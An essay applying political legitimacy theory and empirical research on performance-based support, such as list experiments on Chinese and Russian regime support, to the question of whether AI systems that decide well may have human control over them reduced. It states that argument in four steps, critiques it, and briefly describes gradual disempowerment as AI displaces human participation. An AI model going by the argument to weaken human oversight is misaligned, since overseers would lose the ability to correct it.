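# Can good outcomes make AI decision-making authority legitimate?

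## What legitimacy means and how the argument from good outcomes runs

Political legitimacy is the standing of a government, or of any other body that makes binding decisions, to exercise power over people. Philosophers and political scientists have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states, though the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the same standard to international agencies and local municipalities. The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too. One argument is that people will come to accept AI systems that govern well, and can then safely reduce human control over them.

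Suppose a city has a waiting list for public housing. For years its housing officers matched applicants to flats by hand. Flats stood empty for months, files went missing, and applicants with a friend in the office moved up the list. The city then gives the job to an AI system. Waiting times fall, fewer flats stand empty, and the favouritism stops. One resident, whom the system has placed an hour away from her mother, accepts that these improvements are real but still asks why the system should be allowed to decide where she lives. The city can reply that the system does the job better than the officers did, or that most residents are content with it. Both replies may be true, but she may still think that neither answers her question.

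Her question would hardly arise if the software only ranked applicants and an officer was free to ignore the ranking. AI decision-making authority, by contrast, is a standing power of an AI system to make decisions that bind people. Human control is the practical ability of people to set the aims of AI systems, and to overrule, correct or remove them. An officer who must sign four hundred allocations a day, with no time to read them, has very little control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) distinguishes "governance of AI" from "governance by AI", and the resident's complaint concerns governance by AI.

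### Belief in a right to rule, and the right itself

Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the governed that a ruler or institution is entitled to decide, which a good survey can in principle measure. The sociologist Max Weber used the word legitimacy in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Weber thought faith in a social order makes behaviour more regular and stable than self-interest or habit can. Normative legitimacy is an actual moral right to rule, whatever people believe. Nine in ten residents might wrongly believe that the housing system is entitled to decide, or distrust it even if it has that right.

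Some theorists think this split is too sharp. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. On that account, the city could not establish the system's legitimacy with a poll. It would have to show that the system's authority fits principles its residents already hold, for instance that whoever hands out public flats must answer to the voters.

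Obedience is weaker evidence of legitimacy than either belief in a right to rule or the right itself. A state is an effective authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people are willing to acquiesce, even if it lacks that right. A tenant who takes a flat because the alternative is a hostel has acquiesced, and her signature on the lease tells us little about what she thinks of the system. To consent, she must accept the system's authority and have been able to refuse. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over how free people must be to refuse. John Locke counted tacit consent, but David Hume objected that most states began in violence and that nobody had ever really asked their subjects for consent.

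For AI, the useful notion is revocable consent. Consent is revocable if people can withdraw their acceptance without facing consequences they cannot bear, and if withdrawing it ends or changes the authority. Residents' consent to a system that allocates flats is not revocable if the system carries on as before however much they complain, or if they lose their place on the list for complaining. In the second case, surveys are also hard to interpret, because some people will engage in preference falsification, which means stating a political view they do not hold because their true view is risky to state.

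### Input, output and throughput

People who do accept an authority may do so on different grounds. The best-known way of sorting these grounds comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who developed it largely to explain how the European Union could govern without being a full democracy. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, begins by arguing that people who share a belief in a government's legitimacy feel obliged to comply with decisions that go against their own interests, even when they could easily evade them. Without that belief, a government would either fail to get things done or have to run a police state. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the stakes. A city needs far more of it to tell people where they will live than to change the day of the refuse collection.

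Input legitimacy ("government by the people") depends on who takes part in deciding. The city has it when residents elect the council that sets the housing priorities. Output legitimacy ("government for the people") depends on how well the decisions serve people, so the city has it when flats go quickly to the households that need them most.

Scharpf's account of output, however, includes both a good record and the institutions, such as independent courts, central banks and bills of rights, that protect policy from self-interested rulers and tyrannical majorities. Scharpf adds that strength on one dimension of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness on another. Independent agencies are perhaps the closest existing parallel to an AI system with authority, since they make binding choices and nobody elects them. In constitutional democracies, though, legislatures normally set these agencies'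 purposes and permitted means through ordinary legislation, and can reverse their choices or end their independence. Scharpf describes the European Central Bank as more insulated from politicians than any national central bank has been, because its mandate rests on a treaty.

Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, argued that this scheme left out the process that turns demands into decisions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she called the quality of that process throughput legitimacy, and judged it by efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to the groups that a decision affects. The housing office has throughput legitimacy when the resident can read the allocation rules, learn why she got this flat, and appeal to someone who can change the result. Schmidt concedes that the borders between the categories are fuzzy. For example,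 a tenants' association that lobbies the office might count as input or as throughput. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she argued that a good process is indispensable but no substitute for input or output legitimacy.

Input, output and throughput legitimacy are each used both descriptively and normatively. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses input and output legitimacy to describe why people in fact accept a government. Schmidt, in the journal version of *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, treats all three as normative criteria. "The system has output legitimacy" can therefore mean that residents accept it because of its results, or that its results justify it. The narrower term "performance legitimacy" avoids this ambiguity because it refers to perceived legitimacy that rests on results such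 as growth, order and services.

Taken descriptively, the distinction can be tested by experiment. Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale ran an experiment in which participants, mostly students, earned money in a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote, and the voting rules differed in how much influence they gave each person. The more influence a rule offered, the more people would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Although this could suggest that they valued input for its own sake, Engel concludes that they wanted a say chiefly as a means of sending the money where they wanted it to go. Most participants expected, correctly, that the others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. If the same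 holds outside the laboratory, people might not miss having a say under a system that produces the outcomes they want. However, only part of a small wage was at stake, and by Scharpf's reasoning the need for legitimacy is greater where a home is at issue.

### Specific and diffuse support

The American political scientist David Easton, whose account of politics as a system with inputs and outputs supplied Scharpf's vocabulary, distinguished specific from diffuse support. Specific support is approval of a government for what it currently delivers, as when a resident praises the housing office because it has just found her a flat. Diffuse support is attachment to a system of rule that outlasts bad results. A resident shows it if he has waited three years without getting a flat and still thinks the office should be the one to decide.

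In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written after the Watergate scandal, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. He observed that this small change in wording reflects a change in attitude that "can be traumatic for a system". He also warned that compliance is a sign of support only where there is no coercion.

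Easton's followers often speak of a "reservoir of goodwill" that fills in good years and that a government draws on in bad ones. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested the idea with data from a German panel of about 34,000 people, surveyed repeatedly over 29 rounds between October 2016 and October 2024 (about 338,500 observations). Opposition to dictatorship and identification with Germany barely changed, while satisfaction with the chancellor and the government varied widely, much as Easton would have predicted.

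Other results fit Easton less well. The eight attitudes in the study lay along a single scale from specific to diffuse, with no clear division into two kinds. A change in almost any attitude predicted later changes in the others, so changes did not start at the specific end and spread from there. The effects were uneven, however. When a person's satisfaction with the chancellor rose by one standard deviation, trust in parliament was 0.15 standard deviations higher in the next round, while the effect in the other direction was only about a quarter as large. Evidence that past satisfaction softens later disappointment was weak. Menzner and Schweizer acknowledge that some respondents may have hidden their real views on dictatorship, which could mask a separate layer of diffuse support. The study also covers only one established democracy, where voters can remove the people they are judging.

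### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument from good outcomes can take a definite form.

1. AI systems make better public decisions than the officials whose place they take.
2. Rulers and institutions that deliver good results win the lasting consent of the people they govern.
3. Lasting consent, or good results by themselves, give a ruler or institution the right to decide.
4. So where AI systems decide well, people may safely reduce human control over them.

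Premise 1 is empirical once "better" is defined. The city could let officers and the system handle comparable groups of applicants and compare waiting times, empty flats and successful appeals. The premise would fail if the officers did just as well. It would also be in doubt if the system's advantage disappeared when the city measured something it had not told the system to improve, such as how far people end up from their families.

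Choosing what to count is a moral judgement, because somebody has to weigh a family of five in one room against a man who cannot climb his own stairs. AI systems can bring their own weightings to such choices. In a 2025 experiment that Engel describes, four language models responded to three versions of the trolley dilemma, in which one can save five people by sacrificing one. In two of the versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models readily chose to sacrifice one person. Instructions to reason by a different moral theory easily changed Gemini's answers but hardly changed Llama's.

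Premise 2 is also empirical, and it is much stronger than the claim that people like good results. The consent has to last, so the support must be at least partly diffuse, and fear and resignation do not count as consent. Evidence against the premise would be governments that performed well for decades and still lost their people's attachment, or whose support collapsed in the first slump. Since the premise describes a tendency, one such case would not refute it, but a regular pattern would. Engel gives some reasons to expect perceived legitimacy to diverge from performance. The public may not notice good or bad government, and most solutions to a social problem favour one group over another.

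Premise 3 is a moral claim, so surveys and growth figures cannot refute it. A critic needs a case in which the results are good, or acceptance is wide, but there is plainly no right to decide. One possible example is a neighbour who takes over a family's bank account uninvited and doubles their savings. A defender of the premise must then accept the neighbour's authority or explain how a government differs. Philosophers disagree about the premise because some ground the right to rule in good consequences or superior knowledge, while others ground it in consent or participation. Erman and Furendal assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would damage legitimacy.

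The "or" in premise 3 allows two versions of the argument. Someone who thinks that results alone confer the right needs only premises 1 and 3, while an argument from consent needs all three premises and requires the consent to be real. An objection that defeats one version may not defeat the other.

Step 4 is the conclusion, and it combines a moral claim ("may") with an empirical one ("safely"). It can be false even if the earlier steps are true. A right to decide might hold only while somebody can take it back, which is roughly the situation of Scharpf's independent agencies. The good record might also be a result of human control, in which case a city that relaxed that control would lose the results that had justified relaxing it.

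Step 4 could also go wrong through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This can happen without a sudden takeover, and daily life may keep improving in the meantime. In the housing case, it might begin when the city, pleased with the system, stops training housing officers. If residents voted ten years later to take the job back, there might be nobody who knew how to do it.

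## How good results become support for a government

Premise 2 of the argument, that rulers who deliver good results win lasting consent, combines several steps. A result has to occur, and people have to notice it, credit the government with it, and approve of the government because of it. Finally, that approval has to become a lasting attachment to the system of rule, which Easton calls diffuse support.

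Good results can fail to produce lasting support at any of these steps. In the housing example, only the applicants might notice that waiting times have fallen. Residents might notice but credit the firms that built the new flats. Or they might credit the AI system and approve of it, but turn against it the first year the queue grows longer.

### Noticing the result and crediting the government

Some results are easier to notice than others. Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni (2025), in *Delivering for Democracy*, point out that several autocracies, including Kazakhstan with its road-building programme, have used infrastructure to signal competence, because people can see a new road and drive on it. Democracy Paradox's *The Authoritarian Appeal in Backsliding Democracies* (2022) gives a less showy example from Russia, where civil servants were again paid on time and support for Vladimir Putin grew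 firmer.

Improvements that are harder to see may not increase support for a government. Claassen and Magalhães (2021), in *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy*, followed 91 democracies between 1988 and 2018. Economic growth and violent crime affected people's satisfaction with how democracy worked in their country, but healthcare quality had no detectable effect. The study measured healthcare quality by rates of death that effective care should prevent, and few people can see those rates fall. Healthcare may also change too slowly for a study of year-to-year changes to detect its effect.

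People can also misjudge results that directly affect them. Under President Biden, the American economy grew strongly but consumers remained gloomy. Fukuyama and colleagues attribute this gloom partly to negatively slanted news. Conversely, a government that controls the media can win approval for results that never occurred.

Governments can get credit for results that are partly due to luck. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) came to power in Turkey in 2002, when international conditions favoured growth. Neundorf, Öztürk and colleagues (2021) note in *A loyal base?* that the boom helped to make Erdoğan popular. Governments can also miss out on credit they deserve because of bad timing. According to Fukuyama and colleagues, elected politicians neglect projects with distant benefits partly because a successor may get the credit.

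### From credit to approval

Good evidence links economic growth to trust in government. Besley, Dann and Dray's *Growth experiences and trust in government* (2026) combines 11 opinion surveys covering 3.3 million people in 166 countries and compares age groups that had lived through different rates of growth. People who had experienced more growth trusted their governments more, and the effect was larger in democracies. Growth had no similar link to trust in other people, so prosperity does not seem to make people more trusting in general.

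*Growth experiences and trust in government* found that recent growth mattered most for trust in government, while growth during a person's formative years had no detectable effect. Trust that depends on recent results looks more like specific support than diffuse support. The paper also describes a "trust paradox", in which average trust in government is lower in democracies than in autocracies. Some of that gap may exist because people in autocracies hide their distrust.

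Fukuyama and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys of about 650,000 people. Citizens were more satisfied with democracy in countries with stronger growth over ten years. Satisfaction also rose and fell with growth within Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain. In Greece, satisfaction fell sharply during the debt crisis and has not fully returned, although growth began to recover by 2015. In Spain, it has stayed low despite a reasonable economic recovery. Approval may therefore be easier to lose than to win back, though two countries are limited evidence. Fukuyama and colleagues call their evidence "purely descriptive", since it does not rule out other causes of both growth and satisfaction.

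One such cause is history, which may have left a country with both a capable government and a contented public. Claassen and Magalhães address this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. In their simulations, a rise in growth to five percentage points above a country's average increased satisfaction, and the effect peaked 13 years later at about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). A one-standard-deviation increase in deadly violence lowered satisfaction by 0.13 standard deviations after a little more than a decade. Perceived corruption also lowered it, by about half as much.

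### From approval to attachment

Claassen and Magalhães also measured support for democracy, meaning that people prefer it to undemocratic alternatives. This is close to diffuse support, and it was much less sensitive to results than satisfaction was. The simulated rise in growth did not increase it by a statistically significant amount, even in the long run, and corruption did not reduce it. Violent crime reduced it indirectly, by making people less satisfied with how democracy worked, which in turn slightly lowered their support for democracy itself. Claassen and Magalhães suggest that violence threatens the social order and so brings out authoritarian leanings, but they did not test this.

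Claassen and Magalhães regard the result as good news, because it means that support for democracy can survive a recession. But it casts some doubt on premise 2, because if a recession does not reduce people's support for the system, a boom probably does little to increase it. They also point out that dissatisfied citizens in a democracy can vote out the government and keep the system. If that is why support holds up, a ruler whom nobody could remove would lack the same protection. Their study cannot settle this, because it leaves out openly autocratic states.

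*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) found a larger role for performance. The researchers used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries and counted how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. In Chile, which returned to democracy in 1990, someone who turned six that year has lived under democracy ever since, while someone who turned six in 1975 spent the first fifteen years after that under a dictatorship. The researchers compared such age groups with one another, with people of the same age in other countries, and with themselves in earlier and later surveys.

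Ten more years of democracy raised a person's support for it by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation. Almost all of this came from years in which democracy performed well. The size of the effect depended on how Acemoglu and colleagues defined success:

| What counted as success | Effect of ten more years of successful democracy on support, as a share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | about 4% |
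| Low corruption | about 4.5% |
| No armed conflict within the country | about 5% |
| High public spending | about 8% |

Years under a badly performing democracy made little or no difference.

Acemoglu and colleagues call these effects sizable, but they are small for any one person. Twenty more years of democracy would raise a person's support by 8 per cent of a standard deviation, less than half the gap between people who finished secondary school and people who did not. The study also sets a low bar for success, since a country passes the growth test in any year when it avoids roughly the worst quarter of growth rates in the sample. Support seems to come from avoiding serious failure, and the study does not show that brilliant results would add much more.

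Countries that become democratic often change in other ways too, and those changes might explain the shift in opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this and found that democracy in the ten years before a person's birth had no effect on that person's support for democracy. Living under democracy also did not change people's attitudes to family and neighbours. Immigrants in Europe showed a similar pattern of support based on the countries they had left, although only about half of the estimates for successful democracy were statistically significant. These checks are fairly strong evidence that people learn from living under a democracy that works, but they do not show which feature of the successful years people learn from.

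In one survey question especially relevant to AI, interviewers asked whether it would be good to have experts, rather than the government, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. People who had spent longer under successful democracies were more likely to reject the idea. Good results under elected governments therefore seem to strengthen people's preference for them over rule by experts.

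These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Claassen and Magalhães if attachment builds slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues compared people whose experience differed by decades, while Claassen and Magalhães followed national averages from year to year. An effect of 4 per cent of a standard deviation per decade would hardly show up in a national average after one good year. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that good years added about as much support late in life as early on, so attachment does not seem to be fixed in youth.

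Attachment to a system of rule matters to the argument only if it affects what happens to that system. Acemoglu and colleagues give suggestive evidence that it does. In countries with a long democratic history, stronger support for democracy went with fewer coups and less conflict after an economic shock. Whether poor results bring democracies down is more contested. Fukuyama and colleagues argue that governments must deliver good results to prevent democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, often by elected leaders. Carothers and Hartnett, in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024), accept that governments of any kind tend to last longer when they deliver, but doubt that failure to deliver is a major cause of the recent wave of backsliding.

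*Beyond Performance* (2025), Carothers and Hartnett's reply to Fukuyama and colleagues, compares the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Between 2020 and 2024 income per head grew fastest in the United States, at 1.9 per cent a year, yet it is the only one of the five where they see serious trouble for democracy. Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain have weak economies and distrustful citizens, but have not backslid. Carothers and Hartnett attribute backsliding more to leaders who promised to reform democracy and then attacked the limits on their own power than to poor economic performance. Five countries are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison shows that a dissatisfied public is not the same thing as a failing democracy.

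### Autocracies that perform well

Premise 2 is about rulers in general, so it needs evidence from places where people cannot vote their rulers out. Acemoglu and colleagues offer a partial test. They counted the years since age six that each person had spent under successful democracy, unsuccessful democracy, successful autocracy and unsuccessful autocracy. Because the four counts add up to a total fixed by the person's age, and the analysis already holds age constant, it cannot estimate all four effects separately. They therefore compare the other three with successful autocracy.

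Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible difference in support for democracy between people who had lived under failing autocracies and people who had lived under successful ones. If good performance won people over to autocracy, the first group should support democracy more. The researchers suggest that people may already have settled views of what autocracies deliver, may expect less of them, or may not learn of their failures because the government hides them.

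The test is limited, however, because the surveys measured support for democracy over autocracy in general. A person can endorse democracy in an interview while remaining loyal to an authoritarian ruling party, which is especially likely where the party calls its own rule democratic.

Studies that ask about people's own regimes find a stronger link between performance and support. Chang, Chu and Welsh (2013), in *Southeast Asia*, found that most regimes in the region draw legitimacy from the belief that they govern effectively and with integrity. They also concluded that prosperity is not enough, and that governments had to control corruption, respect the law, treat citizens equally, expand public services and respond to people's needs. Several of these requirements concern how a government treats people, so they belong to throughput legitimacy as much as to output legitimacy. The evidence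 rests on people's perceptions, and somebody who already likes a regime will probably rate it as effective and honest.

Mexico shows how performance can build loyalty over a longer period. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) ruled Mexico for more than 70 years while holding elections with limited competition. Magaloni, who studied the party, told Gultasli in the interview *Prof. Magaloni* that people become more loyal to a regime the more good performance they have seen over their lives. When the debt crisis of the 1980s ended the good years, the PRI relied more on giving benefits to its supporters and withholding them from opponents. After that, a vote for the party was weaker evidence of consent, because a poor family might lose its benefits if it voted for another party.

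Experiments in Turkey separate approval from attachment more directly. Turkey's elections are neither free nor fair, and by 2021 its currency had been losing value for years while Erdoğan's approval rating stayed at 40 to 50 per cent. In May 2021, Neundorf and colleagues ran two online surveys with 5,841 people recruited through Facebook advertisements. They measured "instrumental" support with questions about performance, such as how well the government handled the economy and poverty, and "normative" support with questions about national pride, strong leadership and the mission of the AKP. Some respondents, chosen at random, read a short text about the country's economic crisis.

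In one survey, respondents read the text before answering the questions about support. Among people who had voted for the governing parties, the text cut instrumental support by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale and had no significant effect on normative support. In the other survey, respondents answered those questions first, then read the text and said how they would vote. The text made government voters less likely to choose the governing parties again, but only if their support was already low. Their stated likelihood of doing so fell by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale at the lowest level of normative support and did not fall at the highest.

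Government voters with high normative support responded to the text by blaming external factors more. Attachment can therefore change how people assign credit and blame, an earlier step in how results become support. Loyal supporters may know that prices are rising and still not hold the government responsible, so an observer can learn little from their continued support about whether the government is doing a good job.

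Because Neundorf and colleagues assigned the text at random, they can be fairly confident that it caused the differences. But the text reminded respondents of a crisis they were already living through, and its effects within one short survey may differ from those of several more years of inflation. The experiment also doesn't show where attachment comes from. The two kinds of support were hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match), much as Menzner and Schweizer found that attitudes in Germany lay on a single scale. In the published version, *A Loyal Base* (2024), the team therefore concluded that the two may be more closely related than earlier theory assumed, and that both kept voters from defecting. Some of the normative questions were about Erdoğan personally, so a high score might reflect devotion to him rather than to a system that would outlast him.

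### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

Growth can benefit most of a country at once, but most public decisions leave somebody worse off or disappointed. According to a theory that the American psychologist Tom Tyler helped to develop, people will accept an unwelcome decision if they think the authority made it fairly. Researchers in this tradition stress three qualities in an authority: it lets people give their views, acts consistently, and treats them with respect. If the theory is right, acceptance depends only partly on good results. The researcher Robert MacCoun warned that people care so much about fair procedures that they are "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". For example, a consultation might make people more compliant even if it changes nothing.

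Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, agree that people value fair procedures but think governments can achieve little with them. Much of the earlier research asked people how fair a procedure seemed and whether they accepted the decision, and found that the answers were correlated. But people who get what they want tend to find the procedure fair, which could also produce this correlation. Of 500 articles that Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed in 2009, only 52 varied the procedure experimentally, and only three of those examined whether people accepted the decision.

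A better procedure increases acceptance of a decision only if it makes people think the process was fairer and that belief makes them more willing to accept the decision. The total effect is the product of these two effects. As an invented example, suppose that holding a referendum raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 standard deviations. The referendum then raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations. The outcome, by contrast, can influence acceptance both directly and indirectly, by affecting how people view the procedure.

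Esaiasson and colleagues tested what leads people to accept a decision in 27 main experiments, 18 with imagined cases and nine in the field. In one of the imagined cases, participants said whether they wanted their municipality to ban religious symbols in schools. They then learned who would decide (expert administrators, local politicians or the citizens in a referendum) and what the decision was. Across the experiments, getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted the decision. In two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents also found a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour.

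In these experiments, a favourable outcome is the one a person wanted, which need not be a good one, so the results may not support premise 2. The person's reasons need not be selfish. A driver might reject a congestion charge because it hits poorer drivers hardest, even if it makes the city as a whole better off. The housing system could halve the average waiting time and still send some families where they do not want to live. This evidence suggests that many of those families would reject its decisions, and that a fairer procedure would do little to change their minds.

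In later work, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance for a decision by listening to people and explaining it than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who lost out were hard to convince.

The experiments compare procedures that a democratic government might use, so they cannot show how people would respond to an authority they could not remove. They also measure acceptance of a single decision, and someone may accept a ban on religious symbols without believing that the council was entitled to impose it. Random assignment makes the comparison between outcome and procedure convincing only within those limits.

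The experiments are about setting policy, whereas the resident whom the housing system placed an hour from her mother is objecting to how a policy was applied to her. Most research on fair procedures deals with individual decisions like this, such as the refusal of a building permit. Esaiasson and colleagues caution against applying findings about one kind of decision to the other, but add that in many laboratory experiments on individual cases, too, the outcome mattered far more than the procedure.

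## How much of the measured support for China's government is real

China is the strongest case for premise 2, the claim that rulers who deliver good results win lasting consent. Its economy grew fast for decades, even allowing for doubts about official growth figures. Its people cannot vote their rulers out, yet around nine in ten tell interviewers that they support the government. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government.

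Every survey with direct questions that the political scientist Rory Truex has seen found high support for China's government. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), Truex describes two explanations. Some scholars credit the economic record of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and others credit Confucian traditions of obedience and respect for hierarchy. A third possibility is that many people do not say what they think. The surveys support premise 2 only if people mean their answers and support the government because of its results.

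### Preference falsification and the list experiment

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to help explain why the Soviet Union declined so quickly. He argued that if people hide their real opinions, a repressive regime can look popular until shortly before it falls.

People surveyed in China have some reason to do this, because a stranger comes to their door, asks whether they trust the CCP, and writes down the answer. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents can't be sure that they won't. There are also motives besides fear. Yasheng Huang, another scholar who has run many surveys in China, warns that some respondents treat the questions like an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

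Other people avoid answering. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that about 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in a survey. Non-answers are more common among women, rural people and those with less education. If critics are more likely to stay silent, support measured only among those who answer will look too high. But Li, Lü and colleagues point out in *The shadow of social desirability bias* (2026) that some people may not answer because they don't understand the question.

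Researchers try to avoid these problems with a list experiment, which lets people express an opinion without stating it. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". The treatment group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the national leadership". Respondents in both groups say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

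Suppose people in the control group agree with 1.60 of the three statements on average, and people in the treatment group with 2.25 of the four. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. The difference of 0.65 (2.25 − 1.60) must then come from the sensitive statement, so 65 per cent of people support the leadership. If 90 per cent of similar people said they did when asked directly, the estimate of preference falsification would be 25 percentage points.

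The calculation works only if adding the fourth statement doesn't change how people count the other three, and if people feel safe enough to count honestly. Someone who agrees with none of the statements has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support the leadership. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

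### Results from China

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, from June and November 2020. The samples were matched to the census on age, gender, income and province. Each person answered direct questions about the leadership and then the same questions in list experiments.

Two earlier studies are useful comparisons. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in the spring of 2018. Wenfang Tang placed a list experiment in the World Values Survey of 2012–13, which used face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample. The figures given here for Tang's study come from Nicholson and Huang.

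| Study | Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
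| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Thinks the government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% | 25–29 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Carter and colleagues report an average gap of 28.5 points in the introduction of their published article but 25.5 points in its conclusion. The rounded results in the table imply an average of about 30, closer to the first figure. Either way, they found far more concealment than Tang did.

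They regard even their lower estimates as a ceiling on true support, because some people may fear online surveillance too much to answer honestly in a list experiment. They cite as evidence that support was lower on the questions that mention the leadership less directly. Another explanation is that the questions measure different things, since a person can back Xi and still prefer another country's system of government. If so, support is weakest for the system itself, and that is the closest of the three to the diffuse support that premise 2 requires.

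When Carter and colleagues asked directly about protest, only about 8 per cent of the people who said they would not protest against the government gave fear as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. This share and the 65 to 70 per cent who support Xi add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people probably support Xi and are also afraid to protest. Their support may be sincere, but they could not safely withdraw it, so it is not revocable consent.

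Tang's much smaller gap may reflect an earlier, less repressive period. Nicholson and Huang think real trust may have fallen somewhat between 2012 and 2018, and that the question had become more sensitive. Carter and colleagues blame Tang's method. Some of the harmless statements were about facts someone could check, such as going to a sports match once a week, and respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the items on their fingers in front of the interviewer.

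Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found gaps of 16 to 22 points in an online survey with four list experiments. Truex gives 24.5 to 26.5 points for the version they later published. Robinson and Tannenberg found that wealthy, urban, female and younger people self-censored most. Their sample had too many young, affluent city-dwellers, so the gap for China as a whole might be smaller.

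Other autocracies seem to have such a gap too, though the larger estimates for China are high by comparison. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor combined 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes and found that people overstated their support by 14.2 points on average. The likely range for any one case was 4.5 to 23.9 points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

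Nicholson and Huang offer some evidence that much of the remaining support is sincere. They ran their survey just after China had removed the limit on presidential terms. Among people who gave an opinion when asked directly, 59.6 per cent supported the change. The list estimate was about 37 per cent, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a majority. Respondents were apparently willing to disagree with the leadership when the list hid their individual answers. If so, the 76.7 per cent estimated by the same method to trust the central government were probably sincere.

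Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Some of the exaggeration therefore seems to come from a wish to fit in, although Nicholson and Huang still think fear is the main cause.

### Why list experiments may understate support

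The best evidence against taking these gaps at face value comes from Russia. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a January 2015 survey that showed one group of Russians a list of three politicians and another group the same list with Vladimir Putin added. The first group said they supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, which puts support for Putin at 81 per cent. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him. The five-point difference could be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

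When they repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. Frye and colleagues also found gaps with placebo lists, which work like the others except that the added name is one people should have no reason to lie about. In March 2021, 56 per cent of Russians expressed support for the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro when asked directly, but only 34 per cent did so in the list experiment. The gap for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was also 22 points. Fear may therefore not fully explain the growth in the gap, although it was an obvious explanation after the Russian security services poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the authorities arrested him on his return to Russia.

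Russians were probably not as afraid to criticise Castro as to criticise Putin. A simpler explanation is that people miss some items when a list gets longer. This error, called artificial deflation, would make any popular figure look less popular than he is. Frye and colleagues think Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some preference falsification.

A list experiment and a direct question both put support for Navalny at around 20 per cent. The list should have revealed more support, because people had good reason to hide it when asked directly. The similar results fit this explanation. If lists understate everyone's support, Navalny's true support was higher than either method showed.

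This is a serious problem for the Chinese estimates. In June 2022, Frye and colleagues replaced the lists of politicians with lists of statements, which Carter and colleagues had also used, and the gap grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. If Chinese respondents undercounted by 9 points, as Russians did with Castro in 2015, most of the Chinese gap would still be preference falsification. If they undercounted by 22 points, little of it would be, and if they undercounted by 31, none of it would be.

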